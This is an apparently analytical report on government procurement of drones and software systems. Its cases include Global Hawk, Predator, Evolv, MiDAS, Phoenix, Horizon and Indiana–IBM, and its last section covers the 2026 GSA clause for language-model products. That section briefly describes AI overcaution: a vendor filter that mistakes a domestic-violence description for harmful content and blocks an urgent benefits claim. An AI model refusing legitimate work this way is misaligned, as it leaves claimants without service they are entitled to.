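For three decades, American drone programmes had tended to grow so expensive that the armed forces no longer wanted the aircraft. So when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the programme that produced Global Hawk in 1994, it set only one requirement, the price of each aircraft. The target was an average of $10 million in 1994 dollars for the first ten production aircraft (GAO, *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, 2000). *Innovative Development* (Drezner and Leonard, 2002), an independent study required by Congress, reports that everything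 else was a goal the contractor could trade away.

In the demonstration, Global Hawk showed that a large aircraft could fly itself for more than a day at high altitude and send back good radar images. It supported 11 military exercises and crossed the Atlantic to Portugal. It fell short of its goals for endurance, reaching 32 hours instead of 40, and for cruising altitude, reaching 60,000 feet instead of 65,000. Neither shortfall broke a requirement, because the programme's only requirement did not cover endurance or altitude.

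Mission planning shows what can happen to a property that nobody specifies. The contractors knew when they bid that a planning system fit for regular operations would cost significantly more. The government chose not to pay for one because the programme aimed to demonstrate "military utility", which officials had not clearly defined and which did not include preparing flights quickly. Planning a single flight then took weeks or months, and the test team was soon planning five or more at once. In December 1999, one aircraft cut its mission short and landed under a backup plan whose taxi commands nobody had validated. It accelerated along the ground, turned right and stopped with its nose in the sand. Drezner and Leonard call the accident a direct result of the slow planning process and the hurried test schedule. The government had agreed to the lower quality in this case, unlike in Hart, Shleifer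 and Vishny's model, where the contractor cuts quality without asking.

The programme had already lost another Global Hawk that March because its stop control worked as designed. Staff at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada were testing a code that orders an aircraft to end its flight, unaware that a Global Hawk was in the air over California. High-altitude aircraft can pick up signals from very far away, so the drone received the code and carried it out. Nobody could overrule the command, and the drone crashed. The loss came to about $45 million and included the programme's only complete set of sensors. A written requirement for a stop control would not have prevented this accident unless it also covered who could send the command and how the aircraft would verify the sender. The benefits agency has the same problem with its 60-second stop button, which a mistaken or malicious user could press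 on the busiest day of the year.

The contractor also led the flight tests, a job that normally belongs to a government test centre. Some participants thought this made decisions faster, and others thought it contributed to the accidents. After the taxi accident, the Air Force's test centre said it could no longer guarantee safety unless it was in charge, and it took over in February 2000. The contractor's flight test director had, against his management's wishes, brought in an Air Force squadron that had no formal place in the programme. The squadron supplied up to half of the mission planning capacity, and its operators worked out how to point the sensors at new targets in mid-flight, which the designers had not intended. Most participants considered the squadron's help critical, although the agreement with the contractor did not mention it.

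### Predator fails a test and keeps flying

Predator's demonstration ran from 1994 to 1996. The Air Force approved written requirements for the drone in July 1997, after commanders had judged it useful enough to buy more. Testers first measured a production version against those requirements in October 2000.

DOT&E's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002), from the Pentagon's operational test office, called Predator "not operationally effective or suitable". The Air Force wanted a drone over the target area 75 percent of the time at a range of 400 nautical miles, and the test data suggested about 60 percent. Errors in locating targets were about twice the permitted size. Each aircraft needed preventive maintenance every 19.4 hours on average, although continuous coverage required flights of at least 20 hours. Rain could keep it on the ground. Testers filed 16 reports of mission-critical deficiencies,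 many involving controls and displays that were hard to use.

The Air Force's own testers saw the same problems and still found Predator effective, "but not without limitations and difficulties". They and DOT&E disagreed mostly about which standard to apply. DOT&E judged the drone against the written requirements, while crews in the field used it where it worked well and found ways around its faults. Both conclusions are reasonable, and a buyer could easily reach both about an AI system that is useful on ordinary claims and unreliable on unusual ones. Predator was not unusual among the military systems of its time.

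The requirements came too late to give the Air Force much leverage. Assessments between 1995 and 2000 had already identified many of the faults, but the developers had left many of them uncorrected. By the time the test office published its findings, which clearly measured the system's failure, the Air Force had bought all 12 Predator systems it planned to own and had very little left to withhold.

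The early safety record was also bad. According to Defence Department figures, the first model had 43 serious mishaps per 100,000 flight hours and the next model had 31, though some Air Force officials distrusted these rates. In the five years to 2005 the rate was 14.2, compared with 3.0 for the U-2, a crewed spy plane, and the lifetime rate later fell to about 7.6. Not every lost drone had malfunctioned. The Pentagon had lost about 20 Predators by 2002, and an Air Force official said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* that most of them went down over enemy territory.

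This history supports capability-push up to a point. If the Air Force had insisted that Predator meet its 1997 requirements before deployment, commanders would have gone without a useful drone for years. Crashes also killed no pilots, so the Air Force could accept some accidents and learn from them. But when a benefits system fails, the claimant bears the loss, and the agency may not hear about it.

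The military's decisions after each demonstration seem to have mattered as much as the demonstration itself. GAO's 2006 comparison, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, found that the Global Hawk programme overlapped development, testing and production. Its acquisition cost per aircraft rose by 75 percent, and the Air Force cut the number it planned to buy by 19 percent. That cost includes development, so it is a different measure from the original price target, but a programme that began with price as its only requirement still became much more expensive. Predator's managers chose a more structured approach for its later development, and GAO recommended that the Pentagon learn from both programmes before building its next drone.

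### The legal preference for commercial products

The Air Force chose to hold open competitions, but a vendor with a finished product can also go to court to make an agency consider it. In 2016, the Army was looking for a single contractor to design, build and integrate a new version of its main system for processing intelligence and weather data. Palantir, a data analysis company, already sold a platform that it believed could do much of the work. It wanted the Army to buy such a platform first, then hold separate competitions for any additions.

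Palantir first protested to GAO, which hears complaints about federal purchases as well as auditing them, and lost. It then sued in the Court of Federal Claims and won (*Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States*, 2016). The central issue was whether the Army had followed a 1994 law, from the same period as William Perry's reform of military standards. The law requires agencies to buy commercial products to the maximum extent practicable and, before asking for bids, to find out whether such products could meet their needs. The Army had not properly checked this, even though its own market research recommended a mix that included commercial products, as PubKGroup's *Courts, Boards, & GAO* reported.

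The Federal Circuit upheld the decision in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018). The injunction stopped the Army from going ahead until it complied with the law, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts (2018). The injunction did not require the Army to choose Palantir.

An agency can still insist on safety under this law, because the preference covers only commercial products that meet the agency's needs. Suppose the benefits agency records its limit of 1 wrong flag per 100 honest claims, with its reasons, before it looks at the market. It can then reject a popular product that wrongly flags 3. If it adds the limit after seeing the products, a losing vendor will suspect that the agency chose the limit to exclude its product, and may sue. An unusual safety requirement therefore needs a written justification from the start, which is extra work but probably also improves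 the requirement.

The reforms of 2025 and 2026 strengthened the preference for commercial products. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order requiring contracting officers who want a non-commercial product to explain why, supply market research and get a senior official's approval. Palantir had to sue to make the Army justify itself, whereas the order requires the justification in advance. The overhauled FAR text also favors commercial products.

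Supporters are right that the government has often paid to develop software it could have bought, and that a product with thousands of users has usually lost its most obvious faults. But commercial rules can also remove the stage at which testers find the less obvious ones. Around 2000, the Air Force bought a new series of communications satellites as a commercial purchase under FAR Part 12, so the programme had no separate development phase before production and planned to go from contract to launch in about three years. DOT&E's 2002 report relayed warnings that the satellites depended on control software that two separate projects were still writing. If the two projects' software did not work together, operators could not set up communications for troops.

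Commercial buying may also weaken an unusual protection for agencies that omit a required clause. Under the Christian doctrine, named after a 1963 case, courts can read certain mandatory clauses into a government contract that leaves them out. If federal rules made an AI safety clause mandatory, an agency might be able to enforce it even if its staff forgot to include it. Commercial contracts contain fewer mandatory clauses, so there are fewer for a court to add. The American Bar Association's *Speed or Safety* argues that the doctrine may be incompatible with modern procurement, and recommends that Congress clarify which kind of contract is in dispute.

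### AI that arrives without a solicitation

Palantir at least had a solicitation to challenge. AI can also reach public employees without any competition, and sometimes without a purchase.

Suppose a vendor offers the benefits agency a free three-month pilot of a chatbot that answers caseworkers' questions about the rules. Because the agency pays nothing, its purchasing office may never review the offer, the vendor's standard terms apply, and the agency can't threaten to withhold payment. By the third month, caseworkers have built their routines around the chatbot. If the agency then decides to hold a competition, its staff will naturally describe the product they already know, and the requirements document will contain whatever safeguards that product has.

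Very low prices have much the same effect. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year's access to their AI models for $1. The offers gave agencies an excellent way to find out what the models could do, but also made it easy to start relying on a product before anyone had decided how reliable it needed to be or what it would cost in the second year.

Small purchases can also avoid scrutiny. Federal staff can generally buy something for up to $15,000 without competing offers. At $30 per person per month, a subscription for 40 caseworkers costs $14,400 a year, yet those caseworkers may handle tens of thousands of claims. Purchasing rules base scrutiny mostly on price, which works well for furniture but badly for software that influences decisions about people's income.

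Upgrades are probably the hardest route to notice. For example, the supplier of the agency's existing claims software might add a feature that summarises each file. The agency tested and accepted that software years ago, and it still passes every test in the contract. A caseworker must still approve any decision to stop a payment. But caseworkers now read the summary instead of the file, and if the summary omits a letter about an eviction, they will approve the wrong decision. The upgrade has weakened oversight even though the approval requirement is unchanged.

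City governments are especially exposed when vendors propose the product, because most cannot build their own. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), an interview study of seven cities, found that all seven already used AI from vendors, for purposes including policing, communication with residents and administrative decisions. Five could not develop their own. Employees repeatedly emphasised that AI had to go through the same purchasing process as everything else. Laws, guidelines and office habits that predate AI therefore determined who had a say in a purchase and which values the city used to judge the product. Some of the cities had begun to adapt the process for AI.

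Such a process can be a safeguard, since it forces somebody to ask questions before the city commits. But it normally starts when a department wants to spend money. A free pilot or a new feature in existing software may not trigger it, in which case the people who would have asked about error rates never see the product.

### Evolv and the claims that schools relied on

Even a proper purchase gives little protection when the buyer relies on the vendor's own description. Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through AI security scanners for the entrances of stadiums, hospitals and schools. By late 2024, more than 800 schools in 40 states had them. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, Evolv advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70 percent compared with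 metal detectors.

In October 2022, an Evolv scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 percent. The scanners also flagged laptops, binders and water bottles, and Evolv advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand. The FTC argued that this made the product more like an ordinary metal detector, which costs less. In its complaint, quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the agency said the scanners detected only metal.

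In a settlement the FTC announced in November 2024, Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims about its products and to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The BBC, whose own investigations had disputed the company's claims, reported that Evolv did not admit wrongdoing.

A regulator can therefore enforce honesty about a safety property even when the buyer's contract does not mention it. But the FTC's help came about two years after the stabbing and reached only some customers. It let them cancel their contracts, but a school that cancelled still had to find another way to screen for weapons. The FTC did not set a minimum detection rate for the scanners, because its job was to stop deceptive claims.

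A school district could have protected itself better with a short acceptance test. If testers carry a seven-inch knife through the scanner 300 times, hidden in different bags and pockets, and the scanner raises the alarm every time, the district has good evidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 such knives. At two passes a minute, this takes two and a half hours. The district would also have to count false alarms among ordinary pupils at the same setting, because a scanner that stops everyone will catch every knife. The contract could then require both results and require that both tests be repeated whenever anyone changed the sensitivity.

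Other buyers went ahead despite public warnings. In 2024, Baltimore's public schools signed a four-year, $5.46 million deal with Evolv while the FTC was still investigating the company, according to Government Technology. NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* reports that many customers also stayed after the settlement and said they were satisfied. Rachel Greenstadt, a computer science professor at NYU Tandon, said the technology's gains were real but saw "a big gap between the promises and the reality".

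Customers' satisfaction is poor evidence about the weapons the scanners miss. A head teacher sees the queue every morning, but usually learns about a missed knife only if somebody uses it. The satisfied customers may well be right that the scanners are faster than what they had before, and the scanners have found weapons.

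## Why have buyer-written software requirements failed?

Governments that wrote long software requirements have had failures at least as bad as those of the schools that relied on Evolv's description of its scanners. Four of the best documented are Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, Canada's federal pay system, the UK Post Office's accounting system and a welfare contract between Indiana and IBM. These cases are well known because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often buyer-written requirements fail. They are more useful for finding the stage at which a buyer loses a safety property.

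| System | Safety property | How the buyer lost it |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS (Michigan) | A person checks each fraud finding | The system went live without the check |
| Phoenix (Canada) | Employees receive the right pay | The buyer wrote the functions down, then cut them to save money |
| Horizon (UK) | Branch accounts are sound enough for a criminal trial | The contract covered evidence, but the Post Office avoided an outside test |
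| Welfare modernisation (Indiana) | Decisions on benefits are accurate and prompt | The state let the system spread despite missed standards |

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the MiDAS system to decide who qualified for benefits and who had committed fraud. According to Bridge Michigan, its designers meant it to work without human oversight. In 2015 the system flagged 40,000 people who had made valid claims, and many of them had to pay money back. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

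It is less clear whether Michigan asked for a fully automatic system or accepted one that its suppliers proposed. Either way, the agency did not promise until autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking the findings. The state audit, published the following April, also found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people. The poor notices weakened the only remaining human check, because claimants could hardly correct an accusation without knowing the grounds for it.

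In *UIA Director Dale's letter to the OAG* (2023), the agency's director, Dale, told the state's auditor general that the system's fraud findings had a 93 percent error rate. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a lower figure. Staff were reviewing about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015, and had reversed 47.5 percent of those they reviewed that year. Both figures are terrible, though they must describe different sets of cases.

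The 93 percent figure is the share of fraud findings that were wrong, which can be high even if a system accuses only a small fraction of honest people. Suppose the benefits agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent, and its AI system catches 75 of those. If the system also flags 1 in 100 of the 99,900 honest claims, it makes 999 false accusations, and 93 percent of its flags are wrong. That system would meet the agency's error limit exactly. The agency therefore also needs a limit on the share of flags that are wrong, and it needs the caseworker's approval even if the system passes every reliability test.

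The state settled a class action by claimants for $20 million in 2022, and it chose Deloitte to replace MiDAS for $78 million. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that a later state audit found the agency had also set penalties too low at least 49.4 percent of the time and had not programmed MiDAS correctly.

### Phoenix and the functions that did not fit the budget

Canada's requirements for Phoenix, its federal payroll system, were far more detailed. In 2009 the government began to replace the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees. The department in charge, Public Services and Procurement Canada, chose PeopleSoft, a commercial payroll product, and then looked for a company to adapt it. IBM was the only bidder, according to the Standing Senate Committee on National Finance's *The Phoenix Pay Problem* (2018). The software had to apply more than 80,000 pay rules from 105 collective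 agreements and work contracts.

In the Standing Senate Committee on National Finance's *Evidence* (2018), IBM's managers said the government gave them "a very extensive list of specifications" and authorised the work one task at a time, mostly at fixed prices. One manager had installed PeopleSoft payrolls many times and had never seen a purchase run that way. The government also issued more than 1,500 change orders.

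The trouble with Phoenix, the Canadian government's pay software, began when IBM said in spring 2012 that it would cost $274 million to build and launch (all sums for Phoenix are in Canadian dollars). The government had approved $155 million in 2009. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) found that the department did not consider asking for more money. Instead, the three executives responsible for Phoenix worked with IBM to shrink the project until it fitted the budget.

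They removed or deferred more than 100 important functions, planning to add them only after all 101 departments and agencies had moved to Phoenix. One of these functions was processing requests for retroactive pay, which an employee might be owed after standing in for a manager. They also decided to leave some functions untested, assign fewer staff and cut the gap between the two launch waves from seven months to two. Yet they never re-examined the government's expected savings of $70 million a year.

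The department had listed 984 functions that Phoenix needed at launch. The auditors reviewed 111 of them and found that 30 were missing. Of the other 81, about 16 (20 percent) had failed their tests, and the department never retested them. So at most about 65 of the 111 were both present and working.

Unlike the contractor in Hart and colleagues' model, IBM had the buyer's agreement for every function it cut. Written requirements did not protect employees, because the people who could delete them were judging the project by its cost and schedule. The departments that would use Phoenix never saw the full list of functions, so they could not object to deletions. Phoenix also had less human oversight than the system it replaced. According to IBM, an adviser used to verify each pay amount before the government issued a cheque, but the new process had no such step after data entry.

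A trial in a single department would probably have exposed the damage. The department planned one for 2015, but the executives cancelled it that June because the system had major defects, and they could not reschedule it without delaying the launch.

IBM said it warned the department that summer and recommended launching in July and August 2016. The department replied that Phoenix had to be fully live by April because it had already given its pay advisers notice. The government had given up its fallback before it knew whether Phoenix worked. IBM also had some reason to go ahead, because it could not collect its fee for a readiness report until Phoenix launched, though its managers denied that this influenced them.

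Outside reviews did not help. The consultancy Gartner recommended starting with a few departments and running the old system alongside the new one, but the executives did not consider its report before the launch. Another review concluded that Phoenix was ready, but the executives had approved its questions and its list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. The executives told the deputy minister that everything was ready, and Phoenix went live in February and April 2016.

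A year later, about 51 percent of employees had an error in their pay. By June 2017 the government owed $228 million to 51,000 people and had overpaid another 59,000 by $295 million. The Senate committee put the unplanned cost at about $2.2 billion.

The contract gave the government little remedy. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #24 for Government Operations and Estimates*, a senior official told MPs that the software was working "as we told IBM to program it". IBM had to fix its own faults for free, but not add features the government had forgotten to request, such as support for military service numbers. The responsible minister later called the contract "extremely narrow in scope", in an exchange included in Elizabeth May's *Sue IBM and get our own civil servants to fix this mess*. By June 2022 IBM had received $545 million, according to ITPro's *Phoenix Pay*.

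### Horizon's evidence for prosecutions

Employees could see that Phoenix had paid them the wrong amount, but the subpostmasters who ran UK Post Office branches often could not show that the Horizon accounting system was wrong, because the evidence was in the records of its supplier, Fujitsu. In the *Introduction* to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report, the chair, Wyn Williams, found that bugs had produced "illusory" gains and losses in branch accounts. Some Post Office and Fujitsu employees knew this, but courts wrongly convicted hundreds of subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015.

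The Post Office brought prosecutions itself, so its contract needed to cover evidence, and it did. Fujitsu's *Phase 4 Written Closing Submissions* (2024) to the inquiry trace how the terms changed:

| From | What Fujitsu had to provide for prosecutions |
|---|---|
| July 1999 | An audit trail, and records that were "evidentially admissible and capable of certification" |
| December 2002 | On request, and up to an annual limit: analysis of fault logs, witness statements and employees to attend court |
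| January 2014 | A wider range of data, including helpdesk call logs, plus technical reports and live witnesses if someone challenged Fujitsu's information |

The 1999 wording sounds strict, but it did not address whether Horizon's records were accurate. "Admissible" means that a court may consider a record, but the record can still be wrong. The clause set no limit on how often Horizon could misstate a balance, and nobody could have tested it against a branch's actual cash.

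The later terms came closer, since fault logs might have revealed a bug. But the Post Office had to request analysis of those logs, and the prosecution terms that Fujitsu describes did not require the company to volunteer information about a known bug that might clear a defendant. Other parts of the contract may have required Fujitsu to report faults to the Post Office, but subpostmasters had no contract with Fujitsu and would still have depended on the Post Office to pass the information on.

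Several Post Office witnesses told the inquiry that limits in the contract affected how they investigated and prosecuted. Fujitsu answers that the Post Office had agreed to those limits and could have renegotiated them at any time. Fujitsu has an interest in saying so, but its argument is strong because a prosecutor has its own legal duty to pursue evidence that points away from the suspect, and can't delegate that duty to a supplier.

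The Post Office also had reasons not to look for faults in Horizon. Fujitsu's submission cites evidence that investigators' bonuses depended partly on recovering missing money. When a lawyer asked one investigator whether this had influenced him, he replied, "I'd probably be lying if I said no". Ismay, a Post Office executive who reported on whether Horizon was reliable, agreed at the inquiry that he had been asked for only one side of the argument. The Post Office dropped the idea of an outside review partly because both possible reviewers would have attached significant caveats, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one-sided report*, but a court needed to hear those caveats.

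An acceptance test protects people only if the buyer wants to know the result. For the benefits agency, which may prosecute people its system flags, a better clause would take some of that choice away:

> Within two working days of learning of a fault that could have caused a wrong flag, the vendor shall report it to the agency and to the independent reviewer, with a list of the affected claims. The agency shall take no action against those claimants until the reviewer has checked each claim.

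The inquiry may yet say more about the contract. By July 2026 it had published only the first volume of its final report, on the human impact and compensation. In that volume (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025), Williams wrote that evidence from postmasters and on behalf of Fujitsu might no longer wholly justify his assumption that the current version of Horizon was much more robust than earlier versions.

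Fujitsu's share of the compensation is also unsettled. In June 2026 a committee of MPs urged the company to make an interim payment "immediately", according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* reports that Lee Castleton, a former subpostmaster, is suing Fujitsu and the Post Office for millions of pounds.

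### Indiana v. IBM

Indiana is the only one of the four cases in which the buyer sued its supplier and won. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to modernise what its governor called "America's worst welfare system". People would apply online or by phone without meeting a caseworker, and central staff would decide whether they qualified. The contract had more than 160 pages, plus 10 exhibits, 24 schedules and 10 appendices.

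The state's contract with IBM listed policy objectives, including efficient, accurate and timely decisions, but under its terms these could not change or expand IBM's duties unless both sides agreed to a formal change. A list of performance standards defined those duties, and IBM had to pay liquidated damages (sums agreed in advance) when it missed certain targets. The accuracy targets were stricter than the state's existing ones, but they applied only once the new system was running in every county. The system never reached every county, so the contract's most important reliability requirement never took effect.

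Problems appeared as soon as IBM launched the system in 12 pilot counties. Calls went badly, decisions came late and staff did not follow procedures. The state still approved expanding the system, eventually to 59 of its 92 counties, and added to IBM's work 11 times. In October 2008 a state official rated IBM mostly nine or ten out of ten in a satisfaction survey.

The state's view changed in 2009. In March it sent IBM a list of 36 problems, and in July the two agreed on a plan to correct them. Federal officials then wrote that they had heard of people wrongly losing coverage and of denials that did not properly explain the right to appeal. That autumn the state chose to return decisions to local offices. It could not agree with IBM on a price for the new approach and ended the contract, after paying the company more than $437 million.

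Both sides sued in May 2010. The main question was whether IBM's breach was material, meaning serious enough for the state to end the contract for cause. Under the contract, one breach, or a series of smaller ones, had to be "material considering this Agreement as a whole".

In 2012 the trial judge, David Dreyer, ruled for IBM and awarded it $52 million, though he said that "neither party deserves to win this case" (Law360, 2012). He accepted that IBM had consistently missed targets for timeliness, but reasoned that it had paid the liquidated damages and that the state had received real benefits, including lower costs and less fraud.

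The Court of Appeals reversed the trial judge on the breach in 2014. It looked to the policy objectives and decided that "the heart of this contract" was serving poor people within the limits of federal law, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court*. The court found that IBM had failed to do that, so the breach was material.

The Indiana Supreme Court agreed with the result but not the reasoning. In *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation*, Justice David (2016) wrote that when a contract defines material breach, courts must apply that definition instead of the general law. The contract also prevented the policy objectives from creating duties by themselves. They counted only because the parties had built them into the performance standards, one of which was IBM's "efforts to assist the State in achieving the Policy Objectives".

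IBM therefore lost because it missed standards, and missed policy goals counted only to the extent that a standard mentioned them. The court relied on several failures, none of them decisive alone: the repeated delays, the failure to help the state meet its goals, and the state's dissatisfaction with IBM's work. The state's satisfaction was another of the standards, and IBM's executives had admitted that the state had good reason to be dissatisfied in 2009.

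David also rejected the arguments that had persuaded the trial judge:

- Paying liquidated damages did not excuse the breach, because the contract preserved the state's right to terminate.
- The 2008 recession and floods were no excuse, because IBM had not used the contract's procedures for asking for relief.
- The benefits to the state did not cancel out IBM's failures.
- The state's motives for leaving did not matter.

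IBM could not rely on earlier praise either, because it showed little about whether the state was satisfied in 2009. A buyer may therefore have more room to change its mind in an ordinary contract dispute than in a fraud case, where its earlier payments count against it.

The case went back to the trial court, which calculated the damages in 2017. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld them in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (Justice David, 2019).

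| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Extra cost of moving to the new approach (direct damages) | 125.0 |
| Consequential damages | 3.0 |
| Owed to IBM for subcontracts that the state took over | −40.0 |
| Owed to IBM for equipment that the state kept | −9.5 |
| Owed to IBM for two change orders (about) | −0.3 |
| **Net payment to Indiana** | **78.2** |

Justice Slaughter dissented on the largest item. The state had replaced IBM's system with a more expensive kind that used local offices and more staff, which IBM had never promised to provide. He would have treated the extra cost as consequential damages, which the contract capped at $3 million. Indiana might then have owed IBM money. He also warned that vendors would now avoid the state or charge more to cover the risk. If an agency replaces a failed AI system with caseworkers, the vendor will similarly argue that the agency has bought something different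 and better.

The state's net award was about 18 percent of what it had paid IBM, and it did not compensate the people who had wrongly lost coverage. The Indiana Supreme Court was still ruling on interest in October 2019, almost exactly ten years after the state's termination letter (Indiana Office of Court Services, *Int'l Bus. Machines Corp. v. State*, 2019).

Indiana's lawyers had drafted well in some respects. Without the clause on a series of breaches, or the one preserving the right to terminate, the state might have lost. The benefits agency could copy both and avoid the late start of the accuracy targets:

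> The error limit applies from the first live claim. If the system exceeds it in two consecutive months, the vendor is in material breach. Payment of the agreed sum for each wrong flag does not limit the agency's right to terminate.

### Would vendor-led buying have avoided these failures?

During the Senate hearings on Phoenix, Senator Nicole Eaton asked why the government had not simply invited companies to look at its pay system and suggest a solution. Capability-push buying might have helped in one important way, because the government set its budget three years before it learned the price. If vendors had first proposed working products with prices, the government could have asked for more money or simplified the task before it promised savings and dismissed staff.

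A vendor's proposal might also have led the government to change some of its rules. PeopleSoft could pay a bonus to French speakers from their first day in a job that required French. The government insisted on waiting until the employee had been in the job for five days, so IBM had to alter the code. Starting the bonus on the first day would have avoided that work. But many other rules came from union agreements, and the department could not drop those to suit a product.

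But Phoenix was partly vendor-led, because the government had bought a commercial product and then specified the changes. The Australian state of Queensland did much the same for about 78,000 health employees, also with IBM but with a different commercial product. It changed its requirements during the project and launched in 2010 without a pilot or a period of running the old and new systems together, and many employees received the wrong pay. The director general of Queensland's health department told the senators that other Australian states later asked Queensland what to avoid and introduced their own payroll systems successfully. Testing a system on a small group first seems to matter more than who wrote the specification, and an executive in a hurry can cancel a pilot whether the vendor or the buyer planned it.

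Michigan would probably have done no better with a vendor-led purchase. Vendors sell automation by promising to save staff time, and a mandatory human check reduces that saving. A vendor might have already built a review screen for another state, but Michigan would still have had to turn it on and pay people to use it. Michigan's best chance of a better result would have been to test competing products on past cases before buying, which a buyer that writes its own requirements can also do.

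Rupert Lloyd Thomas, a former Post Office executive who helped choose the sales software, told Computer Weekly that the Horizon disaster began when the project rejected an established retail package and started from scratch. He may be right that a package with many users would have had fewer bugs. It would still have had some, and few of its other customers would have needed records that could be used to send a branch manager to prison. The Post Office would have had to write that requirement itself, and then be willing to accept that the accounts were wrong.

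Indiana designed the system itself, modelling it on one in Texas, and IBM argued that the real problem was the state's plan to do without face-to-face meetings. A vendor that had proposed the plan could not have made that argument. The Supreme Court was not persuaded by it, because IBM had presumably believed it could do the work when it signed. Indiana would have found a breach much harder to prove under a vendor's standard contract, which would have been unlikely to make the state's satisfaction a measure of performance.

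## What does the US clause for language models require?

Most federal purchases of AI start from the vendor's standard contract. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying office, wrote clause 552.239-7001, which overrides parts of that contract for products built on large language models. The law firm Burr & Forman, in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, called the first draft the most comprehensive attempt yet to define contractors' obligations to the government when they use AI on a federal contract.

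GSA released that draft in March and a heavily revised one on 17 June. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and issued the final text at the end of September. The text took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, an official exception to GSA's own regulations. GSA can therefore withdraw it, or make it permanent after another round of public comment. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, reports that GSA planned to add the clause to its catalogue contracts on 6 November, so agencies that order from those contracts would get it without drafting anything.

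### How the clause changed

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | All AI systems | Language models that process government data, except those embedded in common commercial products | Products in which a language model is a material feature, including document and productivity tools |
| Truthfulness and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to keep the system truthful, neutral and nonpartisan | "Unbiased AI principles", with a ban on partisan or ideological judgments | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
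| Government tests | Automated tests at any time | Automated tests at any time | Automated tests, with no pass mark |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| What the vendor pays towards shutting the system down after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, if it broke the neutrality principles | Up to a percentage that the contracting officer fills in | Up to 25 percent of the affected order |
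| Suppliers behind the main contractor | The main contractor answers for them | Duties flow down according to each supplier's role | Duties flow down only to suppliers that handle government data |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to all kinds of AI. Since June, the clause has covered only language models, which leaves out many of the systems that governments use to decide on benefits. The final clause would not apply if the benefits agency bought a decision tree trained on old claims, or a system like Michigan's MiDAS, which predated today's language models.

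GSA's June draft of the clause exempted language models embedded in products such as word processors, according to PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026), but the final text expressly covers document and productivity tools. The clause could therefore apply to an AI feature that summarises files in the agency's claims software. If the agency already has a contract for that software, the contracting officer would first have to add the clause to it.

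Vendors won several concessions in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists a cap on the costs of shutting a system down, protection for trade secrets, and a requirement that the government give vendors written notice and time to fix a problem before terminating a contract for cause.

The March draft and the final text both rank the clause above the vendor's terms. In March, GSA did this by treating the clause as part of the schedule of what the agency is buying, which came first in the FAR's old ranking. According to Wiley, the final clause prevails over conflicting terms of service and click-through agreements. This precedence covers only the clause itself, so the benefits agency still needs its own sentence ranking its error limit above the vendor's licence.

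### Whether the product may refuse

The largest change concerned a vendor's power to limit how the government uses its product. The March draft gave the government a licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing "to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. The law firm Baker Botts told contractors in *GSA's New AI Clause* that these terms would override vendors' safety policies. GSA dropped both terms in June.

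Suppose a manager at the benefits agency asks the system to list every claimant with a foreign-sounding name for extra fraud checks, and the vendor's usage policy forbids sorting people by ethnicity. Under the March draft, refusing because of that policy would have broken the contract. The vendor could still have refused on the ground that the request was illegal, since obeying the law is not a discretionary policy. But it would have risked being wrong about the law, probably without knowing why the manager wanted the list.

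Under an exception in the draft, vendors would not have had to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A vendor might have had to switch off a separate filter that blocked the manager's request, but could have kept a refusal that the model had learned in training. Vendors of two products that behaved identically would have had different obligations. Vendors would also have had a reason to move their safeguards into training, where buyers find them harder to inspect and adjust.

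A limit that the agency wrote would have been safer, because it would not have been the vendor's policy. The agency could not have relied on a similar limit in the vendor's proposal, because the draft ranked the clause above any conflicting requirement in the vendor's quote. The draft let an agency and a vendor revise the licence terms in an individual order if both agreed. An agency that noticed the problem could have used that option to keep a refusal it valued.

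There is a reasonable argument for the March draft. A filter that mistakes a description of domestic violence for harmful content could stop a benefits system from reading an urgent claim. Officials also answer to courts and voters for how they use software, while a vendor can change its policy without asking anyone. But the draft barred useful refusals along with mistaken ones, including refusals that protect claimants from the agency. A buyer could instead limit how often the system may wrongly decline a claim, much as the benefits agency limited unnecessary requests for missing facts.

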